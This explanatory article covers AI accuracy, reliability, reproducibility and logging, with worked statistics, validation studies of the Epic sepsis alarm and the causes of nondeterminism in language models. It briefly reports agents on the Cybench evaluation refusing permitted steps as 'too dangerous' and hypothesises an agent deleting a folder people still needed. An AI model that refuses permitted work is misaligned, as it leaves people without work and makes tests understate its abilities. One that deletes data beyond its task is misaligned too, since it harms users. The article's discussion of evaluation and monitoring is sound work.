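# Accuracy, reliability and reproducibility of AI systems: monitoring, logging and audit trails

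## What accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and logging mean for safety

Engineers and regulators use accuracy, reliability and reproducibility to judge how far people can depend on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Accuracy is how often the system's outputs are correct, measured on stated data with a stated metric. Reliability is how consistently the system performs across repeated runs and the range of conditions it will meet in use. Reproducibility is whether repeating a run, or a whole study, under the same conditions gives the same result. Logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs, supplies much of the evidence for judging these properties, and after an accident it may supply the only evidence.

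Safety depends on accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and logging because people can plan around errors they know about. An operator who knows that a system misses one emergency in fifty can arrange for someone to catch the ones it misses. If the system's behaviour shifts from week to week, last month's error rate is a poor guide to next month's. If nobody recorded a failure, the people who have to prevent another one must guess what caused the first.

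Accuracy, reliability and reproducibility appeared together in European policy in 2019, in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018, published the guidelines on 8 April. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. Under "technical robustness and safety", the group asks for security against attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and systems that are "accurate, reliable and reproducible". The group calls these measures the only way to minimise unintentional harm. In July 2020 it published a checklist for developers and users of AI, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020).

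### How the three properties come apart

Take a phone app that classifies a photographed mushroom as edible or poisonous. Its maker collects 1,000 photographs that experts have labelled, and the app classifies 950 of them correctly, so its accuracy on that set is 95%. This is the ordinary technical sense of the word. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, describes it as how often a system gets the right answer against correctly labelled test data, which developers usually keep apart from the training data. (In data protection law "accuracy" has another meaning, the duty to keep personal data correct.)

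Reliability means that the app's accuracy stays near 95% when the maker repeats the test, and when people use it at dusk, with old phones, or in a region whose species weren't in the test set. Reproducibility, in its narrowest form, means that the same photograph gets the same answer twice.

Each property can hold without the others. Suppose a programmer mistakenly swaps the two labels in an otherwise perfect app. Every answer is now wrong, but the app performs identically in every season and every light. Anyone can also reproduce its answers, because the app is deterministic, meaning that the same input and settings always give the same output. A second app might score 95% on photographs from July and 60% on photographs from November, while giving each photograph the same answer on every attempt. Its answers are reproducible and it is accurate in July, but a forager cannot rely on it in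 November. A third app might contain a random element and get a different fifty photographs wrong on each pass through the thousand. Its score is a steady 95% in every month, but nobody can predict or reproduce its answer for a particular mushroom.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's glossary defines a reliable system as one that behaves as expected even for inputs it has not been trained or tested on. No finite set of tests can fully establish this, so developers can only test widely and then monitor the system in use.

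### Which errors an accuracy figure hides

An accuracy figure counts labelling a poisonous mushroom edible and labelling an edible one poisonous as one error each, although the first can kill someone and the second only wastes a meal. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with a confusion matrix, which sorts every case by what the test indicated and by what was true.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through an example with 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test is the blood level of a protein called PSA divided by the volume of the prostate, and a value of 0.08 or more counts as positive. The paper treats the biopsy result as the true diagnosis.

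| | Biopsy found significant cancer | Biopsy found none |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 489 (true positives) | 1,400 (false positives) |
| Test negative | 10 (false negatives) | 263 (true negatives) |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the test catches = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 489/499, or 98%.
- Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 263/1,663, or 16%.
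- Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 489/1,889, or 26%.

Overall accuracy is the number of correct results divided by all results: 752 out of 2,162, or 35%. A rule that declared every man healthy without testing would score 77% on the same men but miss all 499 cancers. Raising the test's cut-off from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72% and raises specificity to 57%. Accuracy rises to about 60%, but the number of missed cancers also rises, from 10 to about 140. Someone who chose between these cut-offs by accuracy would choose the more dangerous one. Monaghan and colleagues stress that whoever sets a cut-off has to weigh the consequences of a missed case against those of a false alarm, which requires a judgement about harm that the table does not provide.

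Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 2,162 men had cancer, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, about one positive result in 200 would be correct. If 1,000 had it, about half would be. A developer who tests an alarm where emergencies are frequent, and then sells it to places where they are rare, can therefore quote a figure that is correct for the test site but far too high for the buyer. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between populations, although Monaghan and colleagues note that in practice they can shift too.

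The number of errors a system makes is its failure rate multiplied by the number of times it is used, so a system with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Systems with the same accuracy can make very different errors. The 1,000 errors could be harmless slips spread across all kinds of cases. But if 1,000 of the million cases are emergencies, a system that never raises an alarm misses all of them and is still 99.9% accurate.

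The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. In the same study, 6.10% of responses from one model, GPT-OSS, were gibberish. Another, Gemma, produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses. A combined failure rate would count gibberish, which is a nuisance, together with failures to refuse, which are a hazard.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

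Developers often try to show that a serious failure is rare by citing a test in which it never happened. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, that chance is no more than 5% when 0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956 trials.

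Under the general version, the "rule of three", showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p independent trials without a failure. This holds when p is small, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is then close to −p. Equivalently, n such trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a test of that size would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time.

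*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models, in which testers send prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One public set, AdvBench, has 520 such prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the rule puts its harm rate on prompts of that kind below roughly 0.6%. A rate just under that limit would still produce more than 5,000 harmful answers over a million similar prompts.

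Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and her arithmetic supports her. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, finding none in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. A test of this size can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

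The bound assumes that the trials are independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar (the laser sensors on some automated cars), derives the same bound and counts in "units", where a unit is whatever the test treats as one independent draw, such as a single frame or a whole recorded sequence. A sensor that records ten frames a second produces 30,000 frames in fifty minutes, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so fifty minutes on one road provides far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. If the recorded sequence is the right unit, the tester needs 30,000 sequences.

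The figure of about 30,000 trials is also a minimum, because a single failure raises it to about 47,000. The trials have to resemble real use, and a substantial change to the system weakens the case for counting trials of the old version. A count of zero failures also means little if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who are told that no serious effects occurred to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection was. For an AI system, that thoroughness depends largely on what the logs captured and who read them.

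### Why safety needs repetition, and of what kind

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a command line. If a company uses one to tidy a shared drive, and in about one run out of twenty it deletes a folder that people still need, the engineers have to find the cause and then confirm that their repair works. A customer who hears that the problem is solved may want to test the claim. The engineers and the customer need to repeat different things.

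To find out why an agent deleted a folder, an engineer tries to reproduce the deletion. If she succeeds, she can change one element at a time until the deletion stops. To reproduce it, she needs the complete input, including any hidden instructions from the developer, along with the exact model version, the settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) and the state of the drive at the time. Even with all of these she may fail, because small numerical differences on the servers can change a model's answer.

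One clean run is little evidence that a repair worked, because an agent that fails one time in twenty produces a clean run 95% of the time with no repair at all. By the calculation above, the engineers need 59 clean runs in a row before they can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate has dropped below one in twenty. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each combination of model, prompt and settings 100 times and found that about 5.5% of responses were safety failures even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove deliberate randomness from the choice of words. An average like that could come from a few prompts that fail every time or from many that fail occasionally. The remedies differ, so the tester has to keep the results for each prompt as well as the total.

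*The Instability of Safety* (2025) offers one measurement of how much repeating a safety test helps. It gave Llama 3.1 8B each prompt in 20 configurations, varying the random seed and the temperature, and took the majority outcome as the reference. A single response matched that reference 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses matched it 95% of the time. These figures measure the stability of a verdict better than they measure danger. A model that complied with a harmful request in 9 of 20 attempts would count as refusing, even though an attacker who can try again could repeat the request until the model complied.

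The customer's test is also statistical, but an independent investigator carries it out. *Accountability and Reproducibility*, an entry in a handbook on trustworthy AI, defines reproducibility as independent investigators reaching the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original researchers shared. The investigators need the tasks, the scoring rule, the settings, the number of runs and preferably the raw results, but they do not need to get the same output word for word. The European Defence Agency's definition accepts "exactly the same or similar results", provided that someone has specified the criteria for similarity. Without those criteria, a developer could call almost any second result a confirmation.

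If an agent deleted the accounts department's folder last Tuesday, reconstructing what happened takes records made at the time. Rerunning the agent isn't enough, because a rerun only shows what the agent can do, and the web pages, files and model version may all have changed since. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the prompts, any outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning text and planned actions, and its final actions and outputs. It also recommends separate records for each component around the model, such as the filters and the code that interprets the model's output, because the fault may lie there. Such records often contain personal information, so the paper suggests redacted versions for incident reports and fuller ones for investigators.

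### Logs, transcripts, audit trails and monitoring

A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes automatically while a system runs. The log for the agent on the shared drive might hold one line per command, with the time, the folder and the result. A transcript is the stored record of one run from start to finish. It contains the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and their results. An investigator learns from the log that the agent deleted the folder at 14:02, and may learn from the transcript that it was working from an outdated list of unused folders returned by an earlier search.

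An audit trail links records from several places so that an authorised person can reconstruct who or what did something, when and with what result. In this case it would connect the deletion to the employee who started the agent, the account whose permissions it used, the version of the model and the person who approved the command, if anyone did. Monitoring means that people or software watch outputs or logs, during a run or soon after it, to detect failures and attacks. A company that has excellent logs but does no monitoring learns about the deletion when the accounts department complains. If it monitors live but stores nothing, it may stop the deletion and never find out why the agent attempted it.

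Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other organisations. It uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, including transcripts, and "scanner" for an automated method of finding patterns in those records, either in real time or afterwards.

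Their worked example shows why evaluators need transcripts to interpret a score. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Someone who relied on the score alone would have underestimated what the models could do, and in a test of dangerous abilities that error makes a model look safer than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally for tracking an agent's inputs, execution and outputs together, with particular attention to the model's reasoning text, where signs of unsafe behaviour often appear before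 any outward action.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about logging in several parts of its 2020 checklist. Under reliability and reproducibility, the group asks whether developers have methods and documentation, such as logging, to evaluate both properties. Under traceability, it asks whether they can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a decision, and whether they have "adequate logging practices" for recording decisions and recommendations. Under auditability, it asks whether they log the system's processes, outcomes and positive and negative effects, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. In a footnote, the group warns that accuracy is only one performance metric and may not be the most appropriate, and it recommends monitoring false positives and false negatives.

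These are sensible questions, but a developer can answer yes to all of them without committing to much. The group does not define "adequate" or set a maximum error rate, a minimum number of test runs or a period for keeping logs. It wrote the list for flexible self-assessment, so a developer does not have to show its answers to anyone outside the company. The EU's AI Act later introduced binding duties to record events and keep the records.

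## The Epic sepsis alarm and its accuracy in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is an AI alarm within the electronic patient records of hundreds of US hospitals. Independent researchers have repeatedly tested it against its developer's accuracy figure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot tell sepsis from other conditions at first, so a few hours' warning would be valuable.

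Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, released its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record system. Version 1 of the model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item of patient data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said the model has 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

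Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance across all alert thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a hospital cannot tell from the AUC how many of its alerts will be false.

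### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with what happened to each patient. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours of one another, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63 when the team used only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

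The hospital's alert threshold was 6. The published counts are enough to rebuild the confusion matrix at that threshold:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alarm detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and 843 of the 6,971 cases it flagged were sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%). Its overall accuracy was 80%, lower than the 93% that an alarm that never fired would have had.

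Averaged over the study period, the alarm flagged about 22 new patients a day, of whom about 19 did not have sepsis. Another five patients a day developed sepsis without an alert. Staff who responded to every patient's first alert would have examined eight people to find one case. They would already have known about many of these cases, because only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics. By that measure, the alarm could have improved treatment for one in 38 flagged patients.

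Michigan's researchers could check Epic's figure without seeing inside the model because the hospital's records contained the scores and their times, along with the laboratory results, orders and diagnoses that showed who had developed sepsis and when. They could not reproduce Epic's own result because they would have needed the original data, and the three organisations that supplied them are anonymous, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

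The two AUC figures differ partly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that this definition has little clinical meaning, though he does not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Billing practices vary between hospitals, he says, and clinicians miss cases, so a model trained on their interventions learns to predict the sepsis they already recognise.

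Epic disputed the findings in a statement to the press, which Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that checks many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the alarm on. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have pushed sensitivity below 33%, and the choice of threshold cannot explain a low AUC.

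Epic had better evidence from MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with the alarm displayed. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis in the alarm group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and that MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the alarm on for everyone. This is compatible with Michigan's result, because an alarm that is usually wrong can still speed up treatment if doctors and pharmacists have an agreed way of responding to it, as MetroHealth's did. The trial tested the alarm and the staff's response together, so it cannot separate their effects.

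Results from other hospitals are close to Michigan's on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied between sites far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy at any one hospital. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

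### Which predictions count

A sepsis alarm produces dozens of scores for each patient, and an evaluator has to decide which to count. Kamran and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the results. They tested version 1 of the Epic alarm on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off points.

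| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already met the sepsis criteria, when a prediction is no longer useful. Excluding those scores still leaves some from after doctors had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them can raise the score. The score then partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, a problem researchers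 call label leakage. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that came after such orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because a record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The evaluation is also strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test is worried but has not necessarily recognised sepsis. But an alarm is supposed to warn staff before they are worried, and version 1 caught only one case in five by then.

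### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

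The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained version 2 locally. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, roughly double the share for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

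These results agree with Epic's own figure for version 2, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for that figure, so other researchers cannot look up the source.

Performance still varied between sites. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. Version 2 also gives erratic scores in the first hour if the patient has not had a blood count. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so 60% of the remaining cases is about 42% of the Michigan total.

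All four health systems were acting on the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those same orders as evidence of infection, so an alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 came into use, which suggests that the effect was small.

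A silent test, in which the software stores its scores without showing them to staff, avoids the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The patients and scores were the same under all three definitions, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

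Easy cases also raised the overall figures. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without admission, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues excluded all scores recorded after the first lactate order, although excluding scores recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Their conclusion that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

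Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran a silent test at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without retraining the model. Counting one score per hospital stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

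Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting one score per stay overstates a model's accuracy. For a patient with sepsis, their per-stay method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. The hourly method also has weaknesses, because its results depend on the time windows the evaluator chooses. Wong and colleagues, who scored individual predictions over a 12-hour window, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, and local retraining may explain part of the gap. But nurses receive alerts throughout a stay, so the hourly count is closer to their experience.

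Hospitals often mute the alarm for some hours after an alert to reduce the burden of alerts on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce this burden but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate.

A correct alert may still arrive late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning was shorter than that at two of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, Emory (1.9 hours) and MetroHealth (4.2 hours).

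### Tracking accuracy in service

A hospital's test of the alarm on its own patients may not stay valid. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The alarm flagged 9% of patients each day three weeks before the first case and 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and had a third fewer patients. The patients they did have were sicker on average. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

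Alert counts are easy to monitor because the software generates them, but they don't show whether accuracy has changed. Patients may have been sicker and warranted more alerts, and the researchers did not measure how many alerts were correct. To measure accuracy, a hospital needs to store every score with its time, including scores below the threshold, so that analysts can count missed cases and test other thresholds. It also needs the times of alerts and treatment orders, to tell which alerts came before doctors had recognized the problem. Outcomes need to be recorded too, using a consistent definition. Without a record of the model version, analysts could mistake the effects of a software update for a change in the patients.

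Dutta and colleagues had these records and recalculated the AUC for every week of their 24-week study, during which the model did not change. They found no drift. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week, while the two smallest hospitals in the group had 102 between them in the whole period. With that many cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a small hospital could lose a good deal of accuracy before it could detect the loss from its own data. Pooling results would help and does not require hospitals to share patient records. In Wong and colleagues' study of version 2, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and passed on only the results.

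In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in draft guidance that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. It advised manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published that September, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and infrastructure as causes of drift. It notes that developers mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers use, and what prompts them to investigate further. It stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance.

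In August 2026, the FDA (2026) again sought views on monitoring, this time for devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

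Hospitals may have to do some of the monitoring. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. In November 2026 it was looking for US hospitals to help develop a method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

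## Why the same prompt gives different answers

The first version of Epic's alarm multiplies patient data by fixed weights, so the same data always produce the same score. A large language model also uses fixed weights, but it may give different answers to the same prompt. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The rest comes from tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Anyone who wants to reproduce an answer, for instance to investigate a harmful one, has to control both.

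### From scores to a chosen token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

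where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. The software then selects a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example of a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. The example has only four possible next tokens, to keep the sums short.

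| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

To sample a token at T = 1, the software picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and so on. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, and a lower one concentrates them on the top candidate. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random pick and takes the token with the highest score.

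Here a different token changes what happens to the customer's refund, whereas in a chatbot it may only change the wording. The next section covers how much agents vary from run to run.

### What a random seed fixes

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The seed sets where the sequence starts. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed. Both copies sample their tokens at random, but they should produce identical text if their software matches.

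The seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities the software applies them to. If the border between the first two options moves from 0.6370 to 0.6371, a draw of 0.63705 selects a different token. A seed also doesn't stop a web page from changing between two runs, or a company from replacing the model. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect. Models still often give different answers at this setting, although many people expect the lack of random draws to make them repeat themselves exactly.

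### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would have to round when adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4.

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000. The same thing happens with the second 4 and the third, and the total is 1,000.
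- In pairs, 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 is exactly 8. The machine then adds 1,000 and 8, rounds 1,008 to three digits, and gets 1,010.

The true total is 1,012. Neither answer comes from a malfunction or randomness, and the machine will give the same answer every time it adds the numbers in the same order. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a study of the problem, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. One of its demonstrations adds eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different totals.

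Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. The operations that a language model uses to write text don't normally depend on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit. Varying answers are often explained by the cores finishing in an unpredictable order and the chip adding up their results as they arrive, but the lab found this explanation inadequate. Something else has to change the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

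### How other people's requests change the order

A server processes many users' requests in one batch, because a single request would leave most of the GPU idle. Requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish, so its size keeps changing, and the GPU's software divides the work differently for different sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on two cores. When the batch holds one request, the software keeps both cores busy by giving each a pair of numbers, then adds the two subtotals. When the batch holds four requests, both cores already have enough work, so each adds up whole requests from left to right. If a user's numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, the result on the imaginary three-digit machine is 1,010 when the server is quiet and 1,000 when it is busy. Every calculation is deterministic, and an engineer who reproduced the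 whole batch would get the same result, but the user controls only one request and cannot see the others.

Most of these differences have no visible effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four types of chip, repeating each test 50 times with different accompanying prompts, and tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as five points. The large variations occurred where several tokens had a real chance of being selected. This follows from the softmax formula, in which a small change d in one token's score changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. The change is 0.25d for a token at 50% and about 0.01d for a token at 99%.

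At temperature zero, rounding changes the answer only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 50.0% or "butter" with 49.9%. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point puts "butter" first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, repeated them on a server with changing batches, and compared the outputs token by token. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers shared almost no further stretches of text.

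### One prompt, a thousand runs

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further differences appeared later in the text.

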